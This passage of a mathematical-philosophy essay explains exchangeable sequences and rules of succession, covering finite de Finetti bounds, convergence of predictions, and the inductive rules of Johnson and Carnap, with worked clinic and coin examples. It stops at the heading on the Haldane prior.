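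Real sequences end, so it matters how badly the infinite form fails for long finite ones. Diaconis and David Freedman, in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), compared the first k events of an exchangeable sequence of n with the closest mixture of coins. Take the probability of each pattern of k outcomes under the two descriptions, and add up the absolute differences. For events with two outcomes, the total is at most

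4k/n.

The probability of any single statement about the k events can differ by at most half of that. If the clinic's first ten patients are the start of an exchangeable sequence of 1,000, treating them as tosses of a coin of unknown bias changes the probability of any statement about them by at most 0.02. If the sequence stops at 20 patients, the bound on the total difference is 2, which is the largest value that difference can take, so the bound gives no information.

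The proof compares drawing from an urn with and without replacement. Suppose half the balls in an urn of n are black and we draw two. With replacement, both are black with probability 0.25. Without replacement, the probability is 0 for an urn of two balls, 0.222 for ten, 0.2475 for a hundred and 0.24975 for a thousand. By the finite theorem, every exchangeable opinion about n events is a mixture of such urns, so a bound on the difference that holds for every urn also holds for the opinion. Diaconis and Freedman also give examples in which the difference shrinks only in proportion to k/n, where k is the number of draws, so no bound can shrink faster.

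Wagenmakers and colleagues compare using the infinite theorem for finite sequences to using a standard approximation in place of an exact but clumsier distribution. That seems fair, as long as the sequence could have gone on much longer than the part we want to predict.

### When predictions converge on the frequency

For an endless sequence, the probability of the next success is a weighted average of the possible values of θ. The weight of each value is its prior probability multiplied by θ^a (1−θ)^(N−a), the probability of the record given that value.

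That second factor is largest at θ = a/N, and its peak sharpens quickly as the record grows. For example, seven successes in ten favour θ = 0.7 over θ = 0.5 by about 2.3 to 1, 70 in 100 by about 3,700 to 1, and 700 in 1,000 by more than 10^35 to 1. A person's initial preference for 0.5 is a fixed ratio, so a long enough record will outweigh it unless that ratio is infinite.

We can state this convergence in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first describes what the person expects. If someone regards an endless sequence of events as exchangeable, then under their own probabilities, their predictions and the observed frequencies approach the same limit with probability one, whatever their prior. De Finetti proved this for events that either succeed or fail. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, he used it to explain why the frequentist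 practice of predicting with the observed frequency is permissible when the record is long.

Cifarelli, Dolera and Regazzini (2016), in *Frequentistic approximations to Bayesian prevision of exchangeable random elements*, give a rate at which the gap between prediction and observed frequency shrinks. Under suitable conditions, they find a margin for the gap that narrows as the record grows. For any level of probability short of certainty, there is a number of events after which the person can be at least that sure that the gap will stay within the margin over a stretch of any chosen length. They see the observed frequency as a cruder answer than the full Bayesian one, but easier to calculate, and a Bayesian can use their result to judge how much accuracy is lost by using the frequency instead.

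This guarantee covers only what the person thought possible. J. L. Doob proved a very general version in 1949, and Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, explains when that result suffices. If a random mechanism with known probabilities selects θ, Doob's result is enough. But if θ is fixed and unknown, and the prior is just a convenient way to calculate estimates, we have to know which values of θ the guarantee leaves out.

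The other statement applies to each individual record, whatever the person expected. If the observed frequency settles at some value x strictly between 0 and 1, the predictions settle there too, provided the prior gives positive probability to every interval around x, however short. If the prior gives positive probability to every interval between 0 and 1, the gap between the prediction p(a,N) and the observed frequency a/N shrinks to zero for every possible record, including records whose frequency never settles. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, proved a sharp version of this for dice with any number of sides, with bounds that hold for every sequence.

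Two people with different priors therefore tend to converge in their probabilities if they see the same data and their priors cover the same values of θ (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007, *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*). Laplace and the optimistic doctor are an example. Both of their rules are linear in the number of successes, which requires an assumption beyond exchangeability, of the kind that Johnson and Carnap made.

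Convergence can be very slow, however. Imagine someone who examines a coin, puts probability 0.999 on its being exactly fair, and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over all values of θ. This prior satisfies the condition, because every interval has some probability. Here are this person's predictions beside those of three others, when 60% of tosses land heads:

| Prior | After 6 heads in 10 | After 60 in 100 | After 600 in 1,000 |
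|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.583 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| 0.999 on θ = 0.5, the rest spread evenly | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Half on θ = 0.2, half on θ = 0.8 | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| All on θ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The person who gives probability 0.999 to the coin being fair hardly changes their opinion over the first hundred tosses. After 300 heads in 500 tosses, they give heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.556, and by 1,000 tosses they have reached the observed frequency. People who all satisfy the condition can therefore need very different amounts of data. Whether this answers Hume's question about why the future should resemble the past is a separate issue, because the argument starts from someone who already regards past and future events as exchangeable.

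### Opinions that never get there

Drawing without replacement from an urn of known composition can move predictions away from the observed frequency. For the last section's urn of five black and five white balls, the probability that the next ball is black is (5−a)/(10−N). After four black balls in five draws, the observed frequency is 0.8, but the probability of another black ball is only 0.2. The theorem for infinite sequences doesn't apply here because the draws cannot continue past ten.

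In a larger urn, with 5,000 black balls among 10,000, the same four black balls in five draws leave the probability of another at 0.4998. The draws still push the probability away from the observed frequency, but by too little to notice. As the urn grows, with half its balls black, the draws become like tosses of a coin that the person is sure is fair.

If a prior puts all its probability on a single value of θ, the record never changes the probability of heads on the next toss. The ratio of q(a+1,N+1) to q(a,N+1) is then (N+1−a)/(a+1) × θ/(1−θ). The first factor cancels the factor in the general rule that depends on the record, so the odds of heads stay at θ/(1−θ). Someone certain that θ = 1/2, for example, thinks 601 heads in 1,001 tosses only about two-thirds as likely as 600. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, this exactly offsets the factor that would otherwise move their probability towards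 0.6.

Under the prior in the table's third row, split equally between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8, evidence moves the probability of another success towards one of those two values rather than towards the observed frequency. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four. Six successes and four failures therefore leave odds of 16 to 1, and the probability of another success is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or 0.765. After 600 successes in 1,000, the odds are 4^200 to 1 and the probability is 0.8 to more than a hundred decimal places.

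Only the surplus of successes over failures affects these odds, so 501 successes in 1,000 also give a probability of 0.765, although the frequency is 0.501. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) works through a similar mixture of coins with biases of 0.75 and 0.25, in which each success multiplies the odds by three. Someone with such a prior uses the record to decide between two hypotheses, and the exact frequency no longer matters once they have decided.

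If the frequency settles at 0.6, this person will forever give the next event a probability of 0.8. Their opinion was coherent, and it doesn't contradict the result that predictions and frequencies share a limit with probability one, because the person assigned probability zero to a limit of 0.6.

When the prior covers only some values of θ and the observed frequency settles at a value outside them, the posterior probability normally concentrates on the covered value nearest to that frequency. The Kullback–Leibler divergence defines "nearest" here; it measures how fast evidence accumulates against a hypothesis when the data come from a different distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of candidates with a single nearest one, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves it for much larger families.

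The nearest value in this sense can differ from the nearest on the number line. Suppose the candidates are 0.5 and 0.99, equally likely at first, and eight of ten events succeed. Although 0.8 is closer to 0.99 on the number line, this record is more than ten times as probable under 0.5, because two failures in ten are very unlikely when the chance of failure is only 0.01. The probability that the next event succeeds is then about 0.54, and it approaches 0.5 as more events are observed with the same frequency of success.

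Two candidates can also tie. If someone with the prior on 0.2 and 0.8 watches a fair coin, the surplus of heads over tails will drift up and down without settling. Their predictions will keep swinging between almost 0.2 and almost 0.8, while the observed frequency approaches 0.5.

We can therefore predict little about how a person will respond to data from their probability for the next event alone. Porta Mana and colleagues quote an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who would give a probability of about 1/2 both to heads on a carefully inspected penny and to life having once existed on Mars. Five tails in a row would not change his opinion about the penny, but one new fact about Mars could completely change his opinion about life there. They add the example of a trickster's coin, which either always lands heads or always lands tails. Someone who doesn't know which will give heads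 a probability of 1/2 before the first toss and 0 or 1 after it.

All of these opinions are coherent, including those that no observations would change. But people who say they are sure a coin is fair seldom give probability 1 to θ = 1/2, as the last row of the table requires. If 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would change their minds, they already gave some probability to other values of θ, and their prior belongs in the second row.

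## Which assumptions lead to Johnson's and Carnap's rules?

The optimistic doctor of the last section and a doctor who follows Laplace give the eleventh patient different chances of recovery, but their rules have the same form. After seven recoveries in ten, Laplace's rule gives (7+1)/(10+2) and the optimist's gives (7+2)/(10+3). Someone who is almost sure that a coin is fair also has an exchangeable opinion, but no rule of this form describes it. W. E. Johnson and, later, the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for assumptions that lead only to rules of this form.

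### Johnson's postulates of 1924

Johnson allowed events to have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the clinic sorts its patients into three types: full recovery, partial improvement and no change. Let k be the number of types, N the number of events so far, and n_i the number of those events of type i.

Johnson's permutation postulate is exchangeability for several types. His combination postulate treats every possible set of counts as equally likely before any data are seen. Ten patients sorted into three types can produce 66 different sets of counts, from ten full recoveries to ten patients with no change, so each set has probability 1/66.

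Together, the postulates give every particular record the probability

(k−1)! × n_1! × n_2! × … × n_k! / (N+k−1)!

One more event of type i multiplies the top by n_i+1 and the bottom by N+k. The probability that the next event is of type i is therefore

(n_i + 1)/(N + k).

With two types, this is Laplace's rule. Laplace and De Morgan had already discussed the formula for several types, but Zabell thinks that Johnson's version answers an old complaint about the rule. Critics asked why an event should be as probable as its absence before any observations, as it is when the rule gives each of two outcomes a probability of 1/2. With several equally probable types, an event can start out less probable than its absence.

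The formula's result depends on how someone chooses the types. After seven full recoveries in ten patients, it gives another full recovery a probability of 8/13, or 0.615, if the clinic uses three types, and 8/12, or 0.667, if it lumps partial improvement and no change together. Nobody can consistently hold the combination postulate for both three types and two. With three types, the postulate makes all 66 sets of counts for the ten patients equally likely. The probability of no full recoveries is then 11/66, because the patients can divide between the other two types in 11 ways, while the probability of ten full recoveries is 1/66. With two types, the postulate gives each of these totals a probability of 1/11.

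C. D. Broad, reviewing Johnson's book in 1924, admired the mathematics of the appendix that contained these postulates but called it "very bad probability; I have rarely seen worse". Zabell (1984), in *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, quotes the review and reports that Johnson was not entirely satisfied with the combination postulate either. Johnson soon replaced it with something weaker.

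### The sufficientness postulate

The replacement appeared in 1932, after Johnson's death. It assumes that the probability of a given type on the next event depends only on how often that type has occurred and on the total number of events. The statistician I. J. Good later called this the sufficientness postulate, because those two numbers are all that the prediction needs. (Good first wrote "sufficiency", but statisticians already used that word for something else.)

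At the clinic, this means that if seven of ten patients recovered fully, the probability that the next patient will too is the same whether the other three all improved a little or all stayed ill. The postulate doesn't give a value for this probability, and it doesn't require all sets of counts to be equally likely.

Johnson's theorem derives a formula from it. In Zabell's version, the events are exchangeable, there are at least three types, every possible record has a positive probability, and the postulate holds at every sample size. Then there are two possibilities. Either the events are independent, so that the record never changes the predictions, or there are constants α_i, one for each type, such that the next event is of type i with probability

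(n_i + α_i)/(N + λ),

where λ is the sum of the α's. The condition that every record has a positive probability excludes, for example, someone who is sure that all the events will be of the same type but doesn't know which.

Johnson sketched a proof for the case in which all the α's are equal. Zabell completed it and extended it to unequal α's. The main idea is to change one event in the record and see which predictions this can affect.

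Let f(n) be the probability that the eleventh patient recovers fully after n full recoveries among the first ten, and let g(n) be the corresponding probability for partial improvement. Start with six full recoveries, one partial improvement and three patients with no change. Now suppose that the patient who partly improved had recovered fully instead. There are still three patients with no change, so by the postulate the probability of no change stays the same. The three probabilities must add up to one in both cases, so full recovery gains exactly what partial improvement loses:

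f(7) − f(6) = g(1) − g(0).

Next, start with two full recoveries, one partial improvement and seven patients with no change. The same alteration gives

f(3) − f(2) = g(1) − g(0).

The right-hand sides are identical, so the third full recovery changes the prediction by as much as the seventh. The same holds for every count from zero to ten, so the probability of full recovery changes in equal steps as the count rises. The same argument applies to the other types.

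Let b_N be the size of the step after N events. The probability of type i is then c_i + b_N × n_i, where c_i is its probability when none of the N events were of that type. If b_N is zero, the record doesn't affect the probabilities at that sample size, and Zabell shows that it then doesn't affect them at any other. If b_N is not zero, let α_i be c_i/b_N and let λ be the sum of the α_i. The probabilities of all the types add up to one, so b_N × (N + λ) = 1, and the probability of type i is (n_i + α_i)/(N + λ).

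We still need to show that the α's are the same for every sample size. Let them be α after N events and α′ after N+1. Because the events are exchangeable, type i followed by type j is as probable as type j followed by type i. The denominators cancel, leaving

(n_i + α_i)(n_j + α′_j) = (n_j + α_j)(n_i + α′_i).

If all N events so far were of some third type, n_i and n_j are both zero, and α_i α′_j = α_j α′_i. If they were all of type j instead, α_i (N + α′_j) = (N + α_j) α′_i. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves N α_i = N α′_i, so α_i does not change.

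### Negative constants

The theorem allows the α's to be all positive or all negative. Negative values describe draws without replacement from an urn whose contents are known. If the urn holds M balls, m_i of them of type i, the next ball is of type i with probability

(m_i − n_i)/(M − N) = (n_i − m_i)/(N − M).

This has Johnson's form with α_i = −m_i and λ = −M. For the last section's urn of five black and five white balls, α = −5 for each colour and λ = −10.

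Johnson simply assumed that each occurrence of a type makes that type more probable, and Zabell calls this the major gap in Johnson's proof. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, this assumption is unnecessary unless the events are independent. If the sequence can go on forever, the α's must be positive, because negative α's would require N + λ to stay negative however large N became, which is impossible.

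### Two outcomes

The proof uses the third type twice, so it fails with only two types. Suppose every patient either recovers or does not. The number of recoveries and the number of patients then determine the number of failures. Every exchangeable opinion about two outcomes therefore satisfies the postulate, including that of the person in the last section who put probability 0.999 on a coin being exactly fair.

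For two outcomes we therefore have to assume directly what Johnson could prove for three, that predictions change in equal steps as the number of successes rises:

p(a,N) = A_N + B_N × a.

The intercept A_N and the slope B_N may be different for each sample size. The last section's identity, which links predictions at neighbouring sample sizes, shows how they are related. It sets the odds on a success after a successes in N−1 events at p(a,N) to 1 − p(a+1,N). One more success raises the prediction by B_N, so these two numbers add up to 1 − B_N whatever the value of a. Dividing the first number by their sum gives the probability:

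p(a,N−1) = (A_N + B_N × a)/(1 − B_N).

The predictions after N−1 events are therefore linear as well, with slope B_(N−1) = B_N/(1−B_N). If the slope is not zero, turning both sides upside down and rearranging gives

1/B_N = 1/B_(N−1) + 1.

Each new event adds one to the reciprocal of the slope, so 1/B_N = N + λ for some constant λ. The intercept also gets divided by 1 − B_N when we go from N to N−1, so the ratio A_N/B_N never changes. Calling this ratio α, we get

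p(a,N) = (a + α)/(N + λ).

A zero slope means independence, as before.

Only two judgements are needed to fix such a rule. Suppose a doctor gives the first patient a 0.6 probability of recovery, and would raise this to 0.7 for the second patient if the first recovered. The first number is α/λ and the second is (1+α)/(1+λ). Solving for λ gives

λ = (1 − 0.7)/(0.7 − 0.6) = 3,

so α is 1.8. This doctor must go down to 1.8/4, or 0.45, if the first patient fails to recover, and must give the eleventh patient a probability of 8.8/13, or 0.677, after seven recoveries in ten. A doctor who dislikes either number has to revise one of the two starting judgements or give up linearity.

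Giving up linearity can be reasonable. One example is the earlier case of a person who initially thinks that θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. After ten events, this person's probability that the next event is a success is 0.5 if there were five successes, 0.765 if there were six, and 0.798 if there were seven. The first increase is larger because five successes leave the two hypotheses equally probable, while six already make θ = 0.8 much more probable than θ = 0.2.

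### Beta and Dirichlet priors

For an endless sequence, each of these linear rules comes from a prior in the beta family, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(λ−α−1),

with α and λ−α both positive. The uniform prior is the member with α = 1 and λ = 2, and the optimistic doctor's prior, with α = 2 and λ = 3, has a density proportional to θ. The actuary G. F. Hardy proposed the family in 1889, and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth did so in 1897, as a way to describe what someone knows before collecting data. For k types, the Dirichlet family does the same job. Its density is proportional to the product of the factors θ_i^(α_i−1), where θ_i is the long-run frequency of type i.

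Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979) proved in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* that if the prediction is linear in the number of successes at every sample size, and the prior does not put all its probability on one value of θ, then the prior is a beta distribution. The corresponding result holds for Dirichlet priors. Textbooks often recommend beta priors because they are convenient: observing a successes in N events turns one beta density into another, with α increased by a and λ by N. But Diaconis and Ylvisaker point out that many other families also stay closed under new data, so this property, unlike linearity, does not distinguish the beta family. For example, we can multiply every beta density by the same bounded positive function and rescale the results to get another closed family.

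Linearity at one sample size does not guarantee a beta prior, because it constrains only some of the prior's averages. If predictions are linear after N events, the prior must agree with a beta distribution about the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^(N+1), but it may disagree about higher powers. For example, after two events, the prior split between 0.2 and 0.8 gives predictions of 0.235, 0.5 and 0.765 for zero, one and two successes, which are equally spaced. After three events, its predictions are 0.209, 0.32, 0.68 and 0.791, which are no longer linear in the number of successes.

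Actuaries were using linear predictions long before this theorem. Since about 1920, they have set premiums using a weighted average of a customer's own record and the average for similar customers, a method called credibility theory. In the cases the theorem covers, an actuary who chooses fixed weights implicitly chooses a particular prior.

The weights also give the constants a simple meaning. We can write the rule as

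p(a,N) = [N × (a/N) + λ × (α/λ)] / (N + λ),

which averages the observed frequency, with weight N, and the starting probability α/λ, with weight λ. Diaconis and Ylvisaker suggest thinking of the second weight as a "prior sample size". It is as if the person had already seen λ events, α of them successes. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary events, one of which succeeded. The imaginary events don't have to be whole numbers, and they don't have to resemble anything the person remembers.

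### Carnap's continuum

Carnap reached the same rules from logic. He wanted a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he thought this support should depend only on the language in which we describe the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains his construction with four objects, each of which has or lacks a given property.

If the objects are four patients and the property is recovery, there are 16 complete descriptions of who recovers and who doesn't. Carnap called these state-descriptions. If we ignore which patients recover and record only how many, the 16 fall into five groups, which he called structure-descriptions. Carnap required all the state-descriptions in one group to have the same probability, which is the same as requiring exchangeability. He had read Johnson's account of exchangeability and taken notes, but had evidently forgotten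 doing so by the late 1940s.

That requirement leaves the probabilities of the five groups open. In 1945 Carnap introduced the function c*, which gives each group a probability of 1/5. All four patients can recover in only one way, so that state-description gets the whole 1/5. Exactly two can recover in six ways, so each of those state-descriptions gets 1/30. More uniform outcomes are therefore more probable individually, and each recovery raises the probability that the next patient will recover. After two recoveries, that probability is 3/4, as in Laplace's rule. If all 16 state-descriptions were equally probable, earlier recoveries would not change the probability of the next, as with the equally likely colourings of an urn's balls in the second section.

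Carnap's function c* makes the same assumption as Johnson's combination postulate, and for k types it gives type i the probability (n_i+1)/(N+k). Carnap presented it cautiously in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), saying that better functions might be found. Two years later, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, he replaced it with infinitely many functions.

In the new system, a prediction is a compromise between two numbers. One is the observed frequency of the type, n_i/N, which Carnap called the empirical factor. The other is the logical factor, 1/k, the share a type would have if all k types were equally probable. The empirical factor has weight N and the logical factor has weight λ, so the probability of type i is

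(n_i + λ/k)/(N + λ).

The formula's main assumption is that λ stays the same whatever the record. If λ could vary with the record, any prediction between the two factors could be written in this form, because any number between them is a weighted average of them. In 1952 Carnap assumed both Johnson's postulate and the formula. His collaborator John Kemeny showed soon afterwards that the two are equivalent when there are more than two types, which Johnson's article had already argued twenty years earlier. In 1959 Carnap and Wolfgang Stegmüller dealt with the case of two types by assuming linearity.

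With two types, the formula gives these probabilities of another success:

| λ | After 7 successes in 10 | After 10 in 10 | After 700 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.7000 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.955 | 0.6998 |
| 2 (Laplace) | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.6996 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.6980 |
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |

When N equals λ, the data and the starting value have equal weight. If λ is 10, the prediction after seven successes in ten is halfway between the starting value of 0.5 and the observed frequency of 0.7. If λ is infinite, the data don't affect the prediction. Setting λ to 0 gives the straight rule, which Carnap admitted only as a limiting case because it gives some possible outcomes a probability of zero.

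For every λ between these extremes, the distance between the prediction and the observed frequency is λ/(N+λ) times the distance between the starting value and the observed frequency. The distance shrinks as N grows, but it is zero only when the observed frequency equals the starting value. For example, after ten trials, the prediction from Laplace's rule equals the observed frequency only if there were five successes. No positive λ makes the prediction equal the observed frequency at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 alike, although a person might well want that, as the beekeeper in the opening section shows.

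### When the other counts matter

Under Johnson's postulate, the probability that the clinic's next patient recovers fully can't depend on how many earlier patients partly improved and how many didn't change. This is a problem because partial improvement is closer to full recovery than no change is. If seven of ten patients recovered fully, many doctors would be more hopeful about the next patient if the other three had partly improved than if they had stayed as ill as before, but the postulate requires the same probability of full recovery in both cases.

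Johnson did not think his postulate covered every case. He wrote that a logician who proposes such a postulate should also specify when it has practical value. Carnap tried to remove the restriction in his last work on the subject, which appeared in 1980, ten years after his death. He placed types such as colours in a space with distances between them, and added parameters for how similar two types are and how much of the space each one covers. An event of one type can then raise the probability of a similar type more than that of a dissimilar one.

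Good had a different objection, which applies even when all types resemble each other equally. He pointed out that the postulate leaves out the "frequencies of frequencies", or how many types have occurred once, how many twice, and so on. A naturalist who has caught dozens of species only once each has much more reason to expect that many others remain to be found than one who has caught every known species many times. Yet the total catch and the count for a given species can be the same in both cases.

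For example, suppose someone is unsure about λ. There are three types, and the person gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. The first is that the types are equally frequent and will remain so, which corresponds to an infinite λ. The second is that every set of long-run frequencies is equally likely, which corresponds to λ = 3. The person then sees 20 events, eight of them of the first type.

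If the other twelve are all of the second type, the lopsided record is strong evidence for the second hypothesis, and the next event is of the first type with probability 0.391. If the other twelve are split six and six, the record is much closer to what equal frequencies would produce, and the probability is 0.340. The person's opinion is exchangeable and treats all three types alike, but it violates Johnson's postulate. The first type has occurred eight times in 20 in both cases, yet its probability differs because the other counts are evidence about λ.

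Good recommended such mixtures of symmetric Dirichlet priors (those with all α's equal) as often better starting points than any single such prior. This seems right for anyone who would want the data to influence λ. The mixture requires more calculation and doesn't yield the simple formula, but few people who use a rule of succession could justify fixing λ at exactly 2 whatever the data.

Jaakko Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto later weakened the postulate by letting the prediction also depend on how many types have not yet occurred, which matters for universal laws. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews similar postulates for species-sampling models, which generalise the Dirichlet distribution to an unlimited number of types.

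### Choosing λ and the starting values

Johnson's theorem doesn't determine the value of λ, and after ten patients the choice can move the prediction anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Carnap argued in 1952 that we should choose an inductive method as we choose a tool, considering its performance, economy and even elegance. A person dissatisfied with one method may replace it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". For example, someone who feels that a method responds too slowly to the data can choose a smaller λ. Carnap also calculated which λ would give the smallest error for a given composition of the world.

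Someone who treats λ as a tool, and lowers it after seeing how accurate the predictions made with it were, is no longer following any rule in the continuum. If they change λ according to a plan, it would be more accurate to describe the whole plan as one predictive rule and check whether that rule is coherent, as the person with the two hypotheses can do. Without a plan, their predictions at different sample sizes may violate the identity that links them.

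By 1963 Carnap had retreated from comparing inductive methods to tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still allowed people to choose a method based on particular experiences, but thought it better to choose on principle, after settling on a theoretical framework. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, puts more weight on a view he thinks Carnap always held, that a system of inductive logic is more or less useful, and never true or false. The two accounts are compatible if people make the principled choice within a framework they have adopted for practical reasons.

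The choice of language was still a practical one. With equal starting values, a doctor who uses three types of outcome instead of two gives full recovery a starting probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. If λ is 2 in both cases, the probability that the eleventh patient recovers fully is 0.639 with three types and 0.667 with two. Under c*, λ equals the number of types, so the gap is wider, 0.615 against 0.667.

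Carnap's last system dropped the equal starting values, which deals with the problem. If the doctor starts full recovery at 1/2 and each of the other two types at 1/4, with λ at 2, the probability after seven full recoveries in ten is 8/12 however the clinic classifies the other three patients. When we merge types in a Dirichlet prior, we add their α's. The doctor must now choose the starting values, because logic no longer determines them.

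Each revision of Carnap's system admitted more probability functions. Groves counts one in 1950, uncountably many in 1952 and a still larger set in the work of 1971 and 1980. He attributes the growth mainly to technical progress, as Carnap and his colleagues found ways to describe larger sets with a few parameters. Richard Jeffrey, Carnap's student, went further and accepted every coherent probability function, but Carnap always required the function a person starts with, before having any evidence about the individuals, to be exchangeable. He agreed, though, that someone who has such evidence can rationally hold an opinion that isn't exchangeable.

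## Can a coherent person always predict exactly the observed frequency?

The problem with the straight rule, the limiting case of Carnap's continuum, is that it makes the second patient's outcome certain after only one observation. If the first patient recovers, the observed frequency is 1/1, so the rule gives the second patient a probability of 1 of recovering, and if the first does not recover, that probability is 0.

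A doctor who commits to both answers before treating anybody therefore gives probability zero to the first two patients having different outcomes. Exchangeability extends this to every pair of patients, so the doctor is certain that either all the patients will recover or none will. This is a coherent opinion. In de Finetti's urn description, it puts all the probability on the two urns whose balls are a single colour, divided between them in any way. But it is a strange opinion for someone who only wanted to follow the data. The doctor has promised to answer 0.7 after seven recoveries in ten, and is certain that no such record will ever turn up. (The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defended the straight rule, did not treat its answers as degrees of confidence.)

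### Exempting unbroken runs

We can try to save the rule by applying it only to mixed records, those with at least one success and one failure. The person then commits to p(a,N) = a/N for every a from 1 to N−1, and decides separately what to say after an unbroken run. Putting these predictions into the odds formula gives

a/(N−a) = [(a+1)/(N+1−a)] × [q(a+1,N+1)/q(a,N+1)].

So q(a+1,N+1)/q(a,N+1) must equal a(N+1−a) divided by (a+1)(N−a). Only one set of proportions has these ratios:

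q(a,N+1) is proportional to 1/[a(N+1−a)], for a from 1 to N.

With N = 4, the person will see five events. The formula gives 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/4 for one, two, three and four successes, so these totals have probabilities in the ratio 3:2:2:3. We can check the predictions with the odds formula. After one success in four, the odds on another are 2/4 × 2/3, or 1/3, so the probability is 1/4. After two successes, the odds are 3/3 × 2/2, or 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. After three, they are 4/2 × 3/2, or 3, which gives a probability of 3/4.

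The probabilities of no successes and of five successes can still be chosen freely. If both are zero, totals of one, two, three and four successes have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. A person who has seen four successes is then certain that the fifth event will be a failure. To give a fifth success a probability of at least 3/4 after four successes, they must make q(5,5) at least 0.6 times q(4,5).

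Lad, Deely and Piesse (1995), in *Coherency conditions for finite exchangeable inference*, worked out the solution for every N, and Lad and Sanfilippo restate it as their first theorem. The N−1 commitments leave only two numbers to choose, say q(0,N+1) and q(1,N+1). The theorem also limits q(1,N+1). With N = 100, for instance, the probability of exactly one success in 101 events can't be more than 0.097.

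For a small N, an ordinary opinion about an endless sequence can meet all these conditions. Suppose someone thinks that θ is either 0.211 or 0.789 (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/(2√3)), with equal probability. After one, two or three successes in four events, their predictions are exactly 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. After four failures or four successes, they are 3/14 and 11/14, which also look sensible. The agreement ends at the fifth event, since after one success in five the prediction is 2/9 while the observed frequency is 1/5.

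### What it costs to copy every mixed frequency

The probability that the first two events differ shows what the commitments imply for larger N. If a of the N+1 events are successes, the first two differ with probability 2a(N+1−a)/[N(N+1)]. For mixed totals, where a runs from 1 to N, we write q(a,N+1) as c/[a(N+1−a)] for some constant c. Multiplying the two expressions cancels a(N+1−a), so each of the N mixed totals contributes 2c/[N(N+1)], and the sum is 2c/(N+1).

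The mixed q's themselves add up to 2c/(N+1) times H(N), where H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. (This is because 1/[a(N+1−a)] equals 1/a plus 1/(N+1−a), divided by N+1.) Therefore

P(first two differ) = P(the N+1 events are not all alike) / H(N).

The probability on top is at most 1, so the probability that the first two events differ is at most 1/H(N).

Anyone who predicts the observed frequency for every mixed sample of size N must also do so for smaller mixed samples. If we put p(a,N) = a/N and p(a+1,N) = (a+1)/N into the identity that links sample sizes, we get p(a,N−1) = a/(N−1). Someone who commits to predicting every mixed frequency after 1,000 patients must therefore also predict 1/3 after one recovery in three. Lad and Sanfilippo consider this a problem for frequentists, who recommend the observed frequency as an estimate for large samples but would rather not be bound by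 it for tiny ones.

The same commitments apply to the first M events, so the same equation holds for them, with H(M−1) in place of H(N). The probability that those M events are not all alike is therefore at most H(M−1)/H(N). The table gives both limits, with M = 11 for the clinic's first eleven patients.

| Copies every mixed frequency after N events | Highest probability that the first two differ | Highest probability that the first eleven are not all alike |
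|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 0.341 | 1.000 |
| N = 100 | 0.193 | 0.565 |
| N = 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.391 |
| N = 1,000,000 | 0.069 | 0.204 |

Suppose that after seeing 100 patients, some of whom recovered and some of whom didn't, a doctor would always use the observed recovery rate as the probability that the next patient will recover. Before treating anyone, this doctor must be at least 80% sure that the first two patients will have the same outcome. The doctor's probability that between 10% and 90% of the first 101 patients will recover can be at most 0.42, compared with 0.78 under Laplace's rule.

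A person who ignores these limits is exposed to a sure loss. Under Laplace's rule, the first two events differ with probability 1/3. Suppose someone adopts that number, regards the events as exchangeable, and promises to predict exactly the observed frequency after eleven events whenever it is mixed. The limit for N = 11 is 0.331, slightly less than 1/3, so an opponent can combine bets on the first twelve events to win about a fifth of a cent per dollar, whatever happens. To avoid the loss, the person must lower the 1/3 or take back some of the promises.

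The limit falls very slowly as N grows, reaching 0.01 only when N is about 1.5 × 10^43. But someone who commits to copying every mixed frequency at every sample size has to respect all the limits, and only a probability of zero satisfies them all. This person must be certain that the first two events will be alike, as the straight rule also requires, so exempting unbroken runs doesn't help.

Lad and Sanfilippo's second theorem concerns this limit. They state that as N increases, the probability of a mixed total for the whole set of N+1 events tends to zero. That is too strong if we consider a separate opinion for each N, because each opinion can put all its probability on mixed totals, as the one with 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 does. In their proof, they fix a number of events M, let N grow, and show that the probability that those M events are not all alike tends to zero.

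Lad and Scozzafava had earlier said, in *On the predictive use of insufficient statistics*, that copying every mixed frequency is coherent for any one N but incoherent for all N together. This is true of the opinions they consider, which give every possible total a positive probability. If we allow probabilities of zero, the contradiction disappears.

### The Haldane prior

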